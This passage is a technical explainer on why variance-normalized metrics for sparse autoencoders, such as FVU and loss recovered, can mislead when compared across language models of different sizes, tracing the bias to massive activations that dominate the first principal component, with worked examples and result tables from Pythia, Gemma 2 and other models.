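# How variance-normalized metrics mislead when interpretability tools are compared across model sizes

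## What do these metrics measure, and what do they divide by?

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one of the main tools interpretability researchers use to study what happens inside a language model. It is a small auxiliary network that approximates the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few learned patterns. Researchers grade an SAE partly by how closely its output matches those numbers. They usually divide the mismatch by how much the numbers vary, how large they are, or how badly the model predicts text without them. Dividing by the variance gives a variance-normalized metric. All of these divisors depend on the model being studied, so they change when a larger model replaces a smaller one.

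### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of d numbers, called the token's activation. The width d differs between models.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks read the stream and add their output back to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers affect later ones. A single block typically contributes a small fraction of the stream.

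A normalization step rescales the residual stream before each block uses it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Doubling every entry of the stream therefore leaves the block's input almost unchanged. The absolute size of an activation means little, and training does not tie the size of activations in one model to their size in another.

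### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

The TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to models up to GPT-4, takes two lines to write down:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation and b is a learned offset. The encoder subtracts b from x and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, which gives one score for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec stores one direction per feature. The decoder sums the directions of the features that TopK kept, each weighted by its score, and adds b back to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector.

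Dictionaries have more features than the activations they describe have coordinates. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used four features per coordinate and TopK with k = 64, while the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million features. Other designs replace TopK with a penalty on the scores or, as in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, with a learned threshold for each feature. The number of active features then varies from token to token, and researchers report its average, L0.

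Reconstructing activations is meant to help people understand a model, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee understanding. Both Gao and colleagues and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could copy every activation exactly and still teach nobody anything about the model. *SAEBench* describes the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. A perfect score on any metric below means only that the SAE copies the activations perfectly.

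### Why researchers divide at all

The plainest measure of the mismatch is the mean squared error over N tokens:

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

A perfect MSE is 0. The only divisor is the number of tokens, though some authors also divide by d to get an average per coordinate. The result has units, so multiplying all activations by ten and rescaling the SAE to match raises the MSE a hundredfold, even though the SAE reconstructs the activations equally well.

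Vector width also affects how much the error appears to grow with model size. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) compares middle-layer SAEs, both with k = 8, for two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. From the 70-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one, the error per coordinate rises from 0.0854 to 0.1575, a factor of 1.8, while the error per token rises from 43.7 to 161.3, a factor of 3.7. The second factor is about twice the first because the error per token is summed over coordinates, and the larger model's vectors have 1,024 coordinates instead of 512.

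The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that deeper layers have longer activations and a much higher raw training loss. In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that lengths vary "over multiple orders of magnitude" between layers and sites. So that the same training settings would work across sites, they multiplied all activations at each site by a single constant that made the average squared length 1. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept this procedure for the Gemma 3 models, and Karvonen and colleagues use it to apply the same settings across models as well as layers. *FineScope* (2025), a method that uses SAEs to select training data, includes a variance-normalized error in the training objective.

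Scaling all activations at a site by a single constant doesn't change the ratio of squared error to variance, since both are multiplied by the same amount, but rescaling each token separately does. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation vector from its entries, then scale the vector to length 1, before passing it to the SAE and computing any error. Their "normalized MSE" is therefore a different quantity from one computed on raw activations, even though the final division looks the same.

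### Metrics that compare activations

The fraction of variance unexplained divides the squared error by the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

The divisor is the error of a trivial tool that outputs x̄ for every token. An FVU of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means the tool is no better than the trivial one. FVU exceeds 1 when the squared error exceeds the variance, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) states. Explained variance, or R², is 1 − FVU, so its perfect score is 1.

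Both sums run over all tokens before the division, so tokens far from the mean weigh heavily in the divisor. Some software instead computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios, which can give a quite different number under the same name. Delisle and Tan also compute a "content FVU", which leaves out the direction of greatest variance.

The relative error norm uses lengths in place of squared lengths and takes the ratio token by token:

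Relative error norm = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖

It divides by the activation's distance from zero, whereas FVU divides by the distance from the mean. A perfect score is again 0, and an SAE that always outputs zero scores 1.

Cosine similarity compares directions only:

cos(x, x̂) = (x · x̂) / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the original activation and its reconstruction by the product of their lengths. Researchers average the result over tokens. The best value is 1, but a reconstruction that points in the right direction and has half the correct length also gets 1.

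### A worked example

Take four tokens with two-dimensional activations. Their mean is (4, 5).

| Token | x | x̂ | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 3) | 1 | 2 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.990 |
| 2 | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | 4 | 26 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1.000 |
| 3 | (8, 6) | (8, 4) | 4 | 17 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.984 |
| 4 | (0, 10) | (1, 10) | 1 | 41 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.995 |

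For token 1, the error vector is (3, 4) − (3, 3) = (0, 1), with squared length 1. The activation's offset from the mean is (−1, −1), with squared length 2. The activation has length 5, so the relative error is 1/5. The cosine is (3·3 + 4·3) / (5 × 4.243) = 0.990.

The squared errors add up to 10 and the squared distances from the mean to 86. That gives an MSE of 10/4 = 2.5 per token, an FVU of 10/86 = 0.116 and an R² of 0.884. The relative error norm averages 0.225 and the cosine similarity 0.992.

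A second model might have activations twice as far from the same mean, at (2, 3), (6, −5), (12, 7) and (−4, 15), and an SAE that makes the same four error vectors. Because the errors are identical, the MSE is still 2.5. The sum of squared distances from the mean quadruples to 344, so FVU falls by a factor of four, to 0.029, and R² rises to 0.971. The relative error norm improves only modestly, to 0.185, and cosine similarity gets slightly worse, at 0.987.

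The relative error norm sometimes changes more than FVU. Adding (30, 40) to every activation and every reconstruction in the first model leaves the errors and the spread of the activations unchanged, so FVU stays the same. The relative error norm falls from 0.225 to 0.027 because every activation is now much farther from zero.

### Metrics that compare predictions

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss, written CE below, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is the natural one. To test an SAE, researchers run the model, replace the activation at one site with the reconstruction, let the remaining layers finish the computation, and measure the loss again:

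Loss increase = CE(with x̂) − CE(with x)

This metric has no divisor, and a perfect copy scores 0. Delisle and Tan call it the splice cost, and Lieberum and colleagues call it delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues use it as their primary metric, with FVU second, because FVU doesn't measure how an error affects the model's output. In their results, FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but the loss increase was consistently higher on the residual stream. They conjecture that even a small error in the stream reaches everything downstream, while a fairly large error in one block's output is still a small error in the stream's total.

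Loss recovered divides the loss increase by the damage from deleting the activation altogether. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as follows:

Loss recovered = 1 − [CE(with x̂) − CE(with x)] / [CE(with 0) − CE(with x)]

An SAE that always outputs zero gets 0%, and one that reproduces its input perfectly gets 100%. Karvonen and colleagues write the fraction differently, but the two forms are algebraically equal. The forum post *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* sets the baseline at the loss after replacing the activation with its mean, which is more like the baseline in FVU. Its author considers the zero and mean baselines very similar in concept, but they give different divisors, so the resulting scores are not interchangeable.

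Deleting the residual stream raises the loss so much that the divisor is large and scores cluster near the top. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two SAEs, one trained on a hundred times as much data as the other, recover 0.995 and 0.997 of the loss. These scores alone don't show whether the extra data hardly helped or the large divisor makes a real gain look small. Gao and colleagues had earlier raised this problem with their own largest SAE, which recovered 98.2% of the loss even though GPT-4, with the SAE in place, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

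A further option is to divide the loss increase by the model's own loss:

Relative loss increase = [CE(with x̂) − CE(with x)] / CE(with x)

A relative loss increase of zero is perfect. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats when intact, 3.3 with the SAE in place and 13.0 with the activation deleted. The SAE increases the loss by 0.3 nats, so loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/10 = 97%, and the relative loss increase is 0.3/3.0 = 10%. If a stronger model has an intact loss of 2.0 and suffers the same increase of 0.3, its relative loss increase is 15%. The relative loss increase divides by the intact loss, which shrinks as models improve.

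### An old warning about R²

Statisticians knew about this problem with R² long before anyone trained an SAE. In a regression, where a line predicts an outcome Y from a variable X, R² depends on the spread of the data as well as the size of the errors. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (King, 1986) uses an example from Christopher Achen in which two scatter plots have the same fit around the regression line, but R² is 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second because X varies more in the second.

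The arithmetic is short. Williams (2015), in *Computing R2/Evils of R2*, lecture notes for sociology students at Notre Dame, writes it as

R² = β²V(X) / (β²V(X) + V(u))

where β is the effect of X on Y, V(X) is the variance of X and V(u) is the variance of the noise. Set β = 3 and V(u) = 27. If V(X) is 4, R² is 36/63 = 0.57. If V(X) is 9, R² is 81/108 = 0.75, though neither the effect nor the noise has changed. Ranking by R² can even reverse the order of the effects: a population with the weaker effect β = 2 but V(X) = 16 gets 0.70 and overtakes the first. With β = 2 and V(X) = 9 the result is 0.57 again, so two quite different populations look identical.

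Carnegie Mellon University's *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (2015), a lecture for a regression course, states that R² "cannot be compared across data sets". It allows one exception, for different models fitted to the same data with the same outcome variable, but adds that one might as well compare the mean squared errors in that case. Many everyday SAE comparisons fall under this exception. When two SAEs are evaluated on the same tokens at the same layer of the same model, FVU has the same divisor for both, so it ranks them exactly as MSE does. The exception does not cover SAEs on models of different sizes, because their divisors differ.

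The statisticians' remedy of going back to MSE is harder to apply to language models. Achen's two plots measure Y in the same units, so an error of a given size means the same thing in both. Activations in two language models have no common unit, so MSE alone would mostly reflect the scale of each model's activations. Dividing by the variance works as intended when error and variance grow together, as they do under a change of units. It misleads when the variance grows but the SAE's task stays about as hard, for instance when a few enormous values, known as massive activations, stretch the data along one direction that is easy to reconstruct.

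The ratio of two models' FVUs equals the ratio of their squared errors divided by the ratio of their variances. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports that squared error per token grew 3.7-fold from the smaller Pythia model to the larger, while variance per token grew about 18-fold, from 226.7 to 4,131.1. FVU therefore fell to about a fifth, and R² rose from 0.807 to 0.961. The relative error norm worsened, rising from 0.509 to 0.576.

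Some of the difference between models can be real. Gao and colleagues found that, with k fixed, larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same normalized error, which suggests that their activations are harder to compress into a few features. Taken at face value, an R² of 0.961 against 0.807 would suggest the opposite. When two models differ in size, it is therefore unclear how much of a change in score comes from the tool and how much from the divisor.

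## Why do a few directions hold most of the variance, and does this change with model size?

Most of the variance that FVU divides by often lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction in which the activations vary most. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has activations with 768 coordinates. If they varied equally in every direction, PC1 would hold about 0.13% of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share at the model's middle layer as 96.9%. Nearly all of that comes from enormous values that the early layers produce at a few tokens.

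### Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and massive activations

Anisotropy is the broadest term researchers use for uneven activations, covering those that point in similar directions and those that vary mostly along a few directions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) measures it as the largest share of the activations' total squared length that lies along any one direction. The paper measures length from zero, whereas PC1's share of variance uses distances from the mean, so the two figures can differ.

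An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are unusually large at many tokens. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied these coordinates because they interfere with 8-bit arithmetic, which reduces the memory needed to run a model. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, they counted about 150,000 outlier values per 2,048-token text, concentrated in six coordinates.

A massive activation is a single, extremely large entry in one token's activation vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for entries larger than 100 in magnitude and at least about 1,000 times the median. At a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short text produced about 40,000 entries at that layer, and at most four were massive. These always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533,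 at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found no overlap between outlier dimensions and massive activations. By Dettmers and colleagues' definition, LLaMA-2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA-2-13B has 25, and none of them holds a massive activation.

### Length without variance

A large value adds to the variance only if it changes from token to token. Suppose a coordinate equals c at a fraction p of the tokens and zero at the rest. Its mean is pc and its average squared value is pc², so its variance is

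pc² − (pc)² = p(1 − p)c²

If the value appears at every token, p is 1 and the variance is zero, as with the constant shift in the earlier worked example. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw something close to this in the vision model MAE ViT-L, where coordinate 927 is uniformly large at all tokens.

Now let c be 3,000, an illustrative figure, and let p be 1.4%, the share of tokens with very long activations that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2. The variance is 0.014 × 0.986 × 9,000,000, or about 124,000. If all the other directions together have a variance of 4,000, also an illustrative figure, this one coordinate holds 97% of the total.

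Massive activations usually occupy more than one coordinate, but those coordinates rise together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The activations therefore vary along close to a single direction instead of filling several principal components. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between a token's position along PC1 and the length of its activation, so PC1 in that model measures little besides activation length.

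### How early MLP blocks write massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations emerge within a single layer in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B. In 2026, two groups traced these activations to the arithmetic of early MLP blocks.

Most recent language models use a gated MLP block:

MLP(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the token's activation after normalization, the three W's are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The block multiplies two projections of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's size.

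Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked through the consequences in LLaMA-2-7B. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, the output is approximately

λ(s · h)²

where s is a direction in the input and λ is a very large number. Most tokens have only a small component along s. When a token's input does line up with s, the block squares that component, multiplies it by λ and adds the result to the residual stream. The affected coordinates share almost the same s and differ in λ, which explains why they rise together in fixed ratios.

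The massive activation then persists through most of the later blocks because their outputs in these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 64 blocks when attention and MLP blocks are counted separately, the fourth block produces the massive activations and the 62nd cancels them.

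Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption in the formula with λ that SiLU leaves its input unchanged. Of the six models they tested, only LLaMA-2-7B came close to this. They attribute massive activations to a single coordinate of the MLP block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token of a random text, while every other coordinate stayed below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random vectors, moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

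Mao and colleagues found a controlling coordinate in all six models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The responsible MLP block was always within the first five layers, even in a 64-layer model. In their account, too, the output grows with the square of the controlling value, but they propose a different trigger for the growth.

Neither account covers every model. GPT-2's MLP blocks have no gate and so do not multiply two projections, yet PC1 holds 97% of the variance. Delisle and Tan tested the role of early MLP blocks more directly by removing the PC1 direction from one block's output. This raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91 nats in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 10.11 in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. Restoring the original PC1 value at the middle layer hardly helped either model, so the layers in between must already have depended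 on it. But in GPT-2 and both Gemma 2 models, removing PC1 from either of the two early MLP blocks that contributed most to it changed the loss by less than 0.02 nats, perhaps because several blocks together produce PC1 in these models.

### From massive activations to attention sinks

For each token, an attention block scores that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each score depends partly on the scored token's key, a vector that the block computes from that token's normalized activation. The block then multiplies each scored token's value vector, which it computes in a similar way, by that token's weight and adds up the results.

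A massive activation takes effect at the normalization step. Sun, Chen and colleagues report that the two largest entries in LLaMA-2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507, which alone give the activation vector a length of about 2,970. With 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm reduces them to roughly 55 and −32 (before the learned weights) and shrinks an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. The attention block then receives almost the same vector whatever the token was, so the token's key and value barely depend on the text.

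Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the attention scores for such a token tend to be slightly positive, while many other scores are negative. The token therefore receives most of the attention weight and becomes an attention sink. Its value vector contributes nearly the same amount to every later token, like a constant term in a regression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues add that the first token's value vector is close to zero, so an attention head that puts its weight there contributes almost nothing.

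It is less clear how much of the sink depends on the massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first MLP block of LLaMA-3-8B from adding anything to the first token. The massive activation disappeared, and the share of heads with a sink at that token fell to zero, from between 0.85 and 1.0. Mao and colleagues found a weaker effect in LLaMA-3.2-1B when they forced coordinate 894 to a large negative value. The massive activations again disappeared, but the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell only from 0.89 to 0.46.

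Sinks can also exist without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations in models they trained by changing the normalization, but the sinks remained. They could suppress either the massive activations or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes another class of sinks in some models, with different properties from sinks at the first token. Still, sinks in current models usually seem to form through massive activations.

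### PC1's share at different depths

A single very long activation is enough to create a dominant direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove this with a short inequality. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and c the ratio M/R. The largest share of total squared length along any direction is then at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

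where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other activations line up with the first. Take 100 tokens, with a first activation of length 1,000 and the others of length 10. M is 1,000,000, R is 9,900 and c is 101. Even if all the others are perpendicular to the first (α = 0), one direction accounts for at least 99% of the squared length.

The inequality uses length measured from zero, but the conclusion also holds for variance when the long activations are rare. If they make up 1% of tokens, subtracting the mean removes only 1% of their contribution, by the formula p(1 − p)c² above.

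PC1's share of the variance should therefore rise where the massive activations enter the residual stream and fall where later blocks cancel them. Delisle and Tan measured this share throughout Pythia-160M and in three untrained copies with random weights.

| Place in Pythia-160M | PC1's share, trained (%) | PC1's share, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (before any layer) | 5.0 | 4.5–4.9 |
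| Layer 0 | 9.8 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Layer 1 | 21.0 | 4.2–4.9 |
| Layer 2 | 59.4 | 3.9–5.0 |
| Layer 3 | 92.7 | 3.8–4.9 |
| Layer 6 | 92.4 | 3.8–4.4 |
| Layer 9 | 78.1 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Layer 10 | 45.4 | 4.0–4.5 |
| Layer 11 | 64.0 | 4.1–4.4 |
| After final normalization | 6.0 | 3.9–4.1 |

The untrained models stay between about 4% and 5% at every depth, so the concentration comes from training, not from the architecture alone. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the long first token and the dominant direction both appear early in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, around step 1,000 of 143,000. The drop to 6% after the final normalization makes sense because that step gives all tokens a similar length.

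Other models follow the same broad pattern. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds 94% of the variance at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and 11% at layer 23, the last layer. In Qwen3-8B, it holds 99.7% at layer 7, 99.1% at layer 18 and 75% at layer 30. Measuring two models at different depths can therefore be enough to make their PC1 shares differ.

### Does concentration grow with size?

Delisle and Tan also measured PC1's share at the middle layer of nine models, on the same test text.

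| Model | PC1's share (%) | All other directions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 18.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.1 |

Within Pythia, the share rises steeply from 70 to 160 million parameters, rises a little more by 1.4 billion, and then falls slightly. In Gemma 2, it falls as the model grows. Family matters much more than size among the models in the table. The four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters range from 69% to 99.9%, and GPT-2, one of the smallest models, has a higher share than Pythia-6.9B.

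The right-hand column matters more for FVU because it shows the variance that PC1 does not explain. PC1 explains 96.7% of the variance in Llama and 99.9% in Qwen, a difference of only 3.2 percentage points, but the fraction outside PC1 is about 30 times as large in Llama.

Even the rise within Pythia is hard to attribute to size alone. Pythia-70M has six layers, and Delisle and Tan measured it at layer 3. In Pythia-160M, the share of variance jumps by 33 percentage points between layers 2 and 3, so a small difference in where the massive activations first appear could produce the whole gap between the two models. In several models, the share also depends heavily on whether the measurement includes the first token of each text.

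The magnitude of the massive activations doesn't grow steadily with model size either. Sun, Chen and colleagues report maximum values of about 2,600 in LLaMA-2 7B, 1,300 in the 13B model and more than 15,000 in the 70B model.

PC1 can be dominant even in models with far fewer than 6 billion parameters, as GPT-2 and Pythia-160M show. The idea that outliers belong to large models goes back to Dettmers and colleagues. In their tests, the share of layers with outlier dimensions jumped from 65% to 100% between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. They concluded that perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) predicts this shift better than size does, and that smaller models already show the trend leading up to it. Their result concerns outlier dimensions, not massive activations.

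Comparing models of equal size tests more directly whether size is responsible. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examines two generations of OLMo, an open model family, each with 7 billion parameters. The earlier model has massive activations and depends on them, since setting them to zero raises its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7 to more than 15,000. The paper found none in the later model, OLMo-2-7B. Parameter count can't explain this difference, but the models differ in more than one way, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

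### Designs that reduce massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if massive activations exist to provide a constant term in attention, a model that already has such a term won't need them. They gave each attention head an extra learned key and value, independent of the text, and trained GPT-2 from scratch. The massive activations disappeared, and the model reached the same loss.

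Adding extra keys and values did not work in a larger model. Owen and colleagues trained several versions of a LLaMA-style model with 1 billion parameters on the same data. The largest entry was 1,416 in the ordinary version and 1,512 in the version with extra keys and values. Replacing the normalization layers with a scaled tanh function, which squashes large inputs, cut the largest entry to 47, while average accuracy on a set of language tasks fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. Target variance rescaling, which controls the spread of the weights during training, cut the largest entry to 235 and raised accuracy to 52.5%. Combining it with the tanh function gave a largest entry of 45 and an accuracy of 50.3%.

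At one model size, the largest entry varied thirtyfold across these runs, which is strong evidence that design and training choices matter. Some concentration of attention remained in every run.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) targets attention sinks directly. Its models multiply the output of each attention operation by a gate that depends on the current token and is often close to zero, so a head no longer needs to place its weight on a sink to contribute almost nothing. Both ordinary and mixture-of-experts models (which activate only part of their weights for each token) showed no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. PC1 could still dominate in these models, because massive activations can occur without sinks.

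The clearest demonstration for variance itself comes from vision models. In DINOv2-base, an image model, a few patches have activation vectors with extremely large norms, and Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance across patches. A version trained with registers, which are extra tokens that carry no part of the image, stores these large values outside the patches, and PC1 holds 4.0% of the variance across its patches. Redirecting the output of 50 neurons into a register added after training achieves the same reduction, but redirecting the output of only two neurons leaves PC1 with 76% of the variance.

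Comparing an older model with a newer, larger one may mix the effect of size with the effect of a change in architecture. If the newer design has weaker massive activations, the variance that the metric divides by shrinks for reasons unrelated to size.

### What PC1 does for the model

To test whether PC1 is a useless by-product that researchers could ignore, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the average over all tokens and left every other direction unchanged. In a second version, they used the average over tokens at the same position in the text.

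| Model | Intact loss | PC1 set to overall mean | PC1 set to mean for its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 |

Using the overall mean raises the loss in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rises from 2.58 to 8.44 nats, so the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls from about 1 in 13 to 1 in 4,600. The same edit along a random direction raises the loss by no more than about 0.01 nats in any model. The increase in loss doesn't follow PC1's share of variance very closely. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest share in the table, but its loss still rises more than Pythia-160M's.

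The last column shows that in GPT-2, Llama and the Gemma models, a token's position is enough to restore almost all of the performance, which is consistent with the direction carrying a fixed value at the first token. Position is not enough for Qwen or Pythia-6.9B, probably because their massive activations also occur at tokens whose position varies from text to text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that fixing massive activations at their mean does no harm. This only seems to contradict the results above, because they averaged each massive activation only over its own occurrences, so the large value stayed where it was. With that substitution, LLaMA-2-7B kept its perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text. When they set the same few entries to zero, its predictions collapsed.

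Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing test on many more models and found no consistent relation between its effect and model size. In the Gemma 3 family, zeroing raised perplexity from 9.8 to 10.2 in the 1B model, from 6.9 to 172 in the 4B model and from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12B model.

PC1 reveals little about the text, even where the model depends on it. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognize sentiment, news topic and emotion from activations averaged over each text. Across eight models, classifiers that used only PC1 averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, compared with 79% to 86% for classifiers that used the whole activation. Removing PC1 from the whole activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model.

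## Do larger models look better reconstructed than they are?

In the Pythia family, larger models look better reconstructed than they are, up to 1.4 billion parameters. From the 70-million-parameter model to the 1.4-billion-parameter one, FVU falls by more than half while the error outside PC1 doubles. In Gemma 2, the larger model looks worse reconstructed than it is. It has a much higher FVU than the smaller model, although its SAE reconstructs everything outside PC1 almost as well.

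### The Pythia and Gemma 2 series

Both results come from Delisle and Tan, who used the same settings for every model (k = 64 and four features per coordinate). They trained each SAE at the middle layer on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and scored it on 200,000 tokens from the test set. They then averaged the scores over three or five SAEs that differed only in random seed. Content FVU leaves PC1 out of both the squared error and the variance.

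| Model | Variance outside PC1 (%) | FVU (%) | Content FVU (%) | Content FVU ÷ FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 18.1 | 2.04 | 11.3 | 5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.9 | 1.03 | 14.9 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.8 | 0.86 | 22.7 | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4.5 | 1.28 | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.4 | 4.67 | 20.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.7 | 6.67 | 21.7 | 3.3 |

Because the SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, FVU is very nearly content FVU multiplied by the share of variance outside PC1. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, content FVU doubles (a factor of 2.01), but the share outside PC1 shrinks to about a fifth of its earlier value (a factor of 0.21). Together these changes multiply FVU by 0.42, so it drops from 2.04% to 0.86%. The dominance factor (last column), by which FVU understates the content error, grows from 5.5 to 26.4.

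The pattern stops at 1.4 billion parameters. From there to 6.9 billion, the share outside PC1 goes back up by 19% and content FVU rises by 25%. Together they raise FVU by 48%, about twice the increase in content FVU. The 70M SAE ranks last of the four Pythia SAEs by FVU but first by content FVU.

In Gemma 2, FVU rises by 43% from the 2B model to the 9B model, but content FVU rises by only 4%. The rest of the increase comes from the share of variance outside PC1, which grows by a factor of 1.37. Even the 4% is uncertain, because when Delisle and Tan instead scored one SAE per model on 100,000 training activations, the content errors were 20.7% and 21.0%, a relative difference of less than 2%.

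The direction of the bias in Gemma 2 also depends on which tokens are included. Delisle and Tan tested the released Gemma Scope SAEs on the same two models but excluded special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. Without these tokens, the ratio of content FVU to FVU at the middle layers implies that PC1's share of the variance rises with model size, from about 20% in the 2B model to 36% in the 9B model.

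Two of these SAEs are closely matched. Each has 16,384 features, and the average number active, 82 in the 2B model and 127 in the 9B model, is about 3.5% of the activation's width. FVU falls from 20.6% in the 2B model to 18.1% in the 9B model, while content FVU rises from 25.7% to 28.2%. Without the special tokens, Gemma 2 shows the same bias as the smaller Pythia models.

### How much of the rise comes from a fixed k?

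Content FVU excludes PC1, but the doubling within Pythia still doesn't show that SAEs work worse on larger models. Delisle and Tan allowed 64 active features at every size while the activation grew from 512 coordinates to 4,096, so the number of active features fell from 12.5% of the number of coordinates in the smallest model to 1.6% in the largest.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a useful check because it has a direct solution, so its results can't be due to too few training steps. Delisle and Tan set PC1 aside and rebuilt the rest of the activation from the next 64 principal components. They also tried an adaptive version, which picks the 64 components with the largest values for each token. The table gives content FVU for both versions and for the SAE on the same activations.

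| Model | 64 as a share of width (%) | Fixed PCA (%) | Adaptive PCA (%) | SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.5 | 33.6 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 8.3 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 15.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.1 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 22.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.6 | 74.5 | 63.9 | 28.2 |

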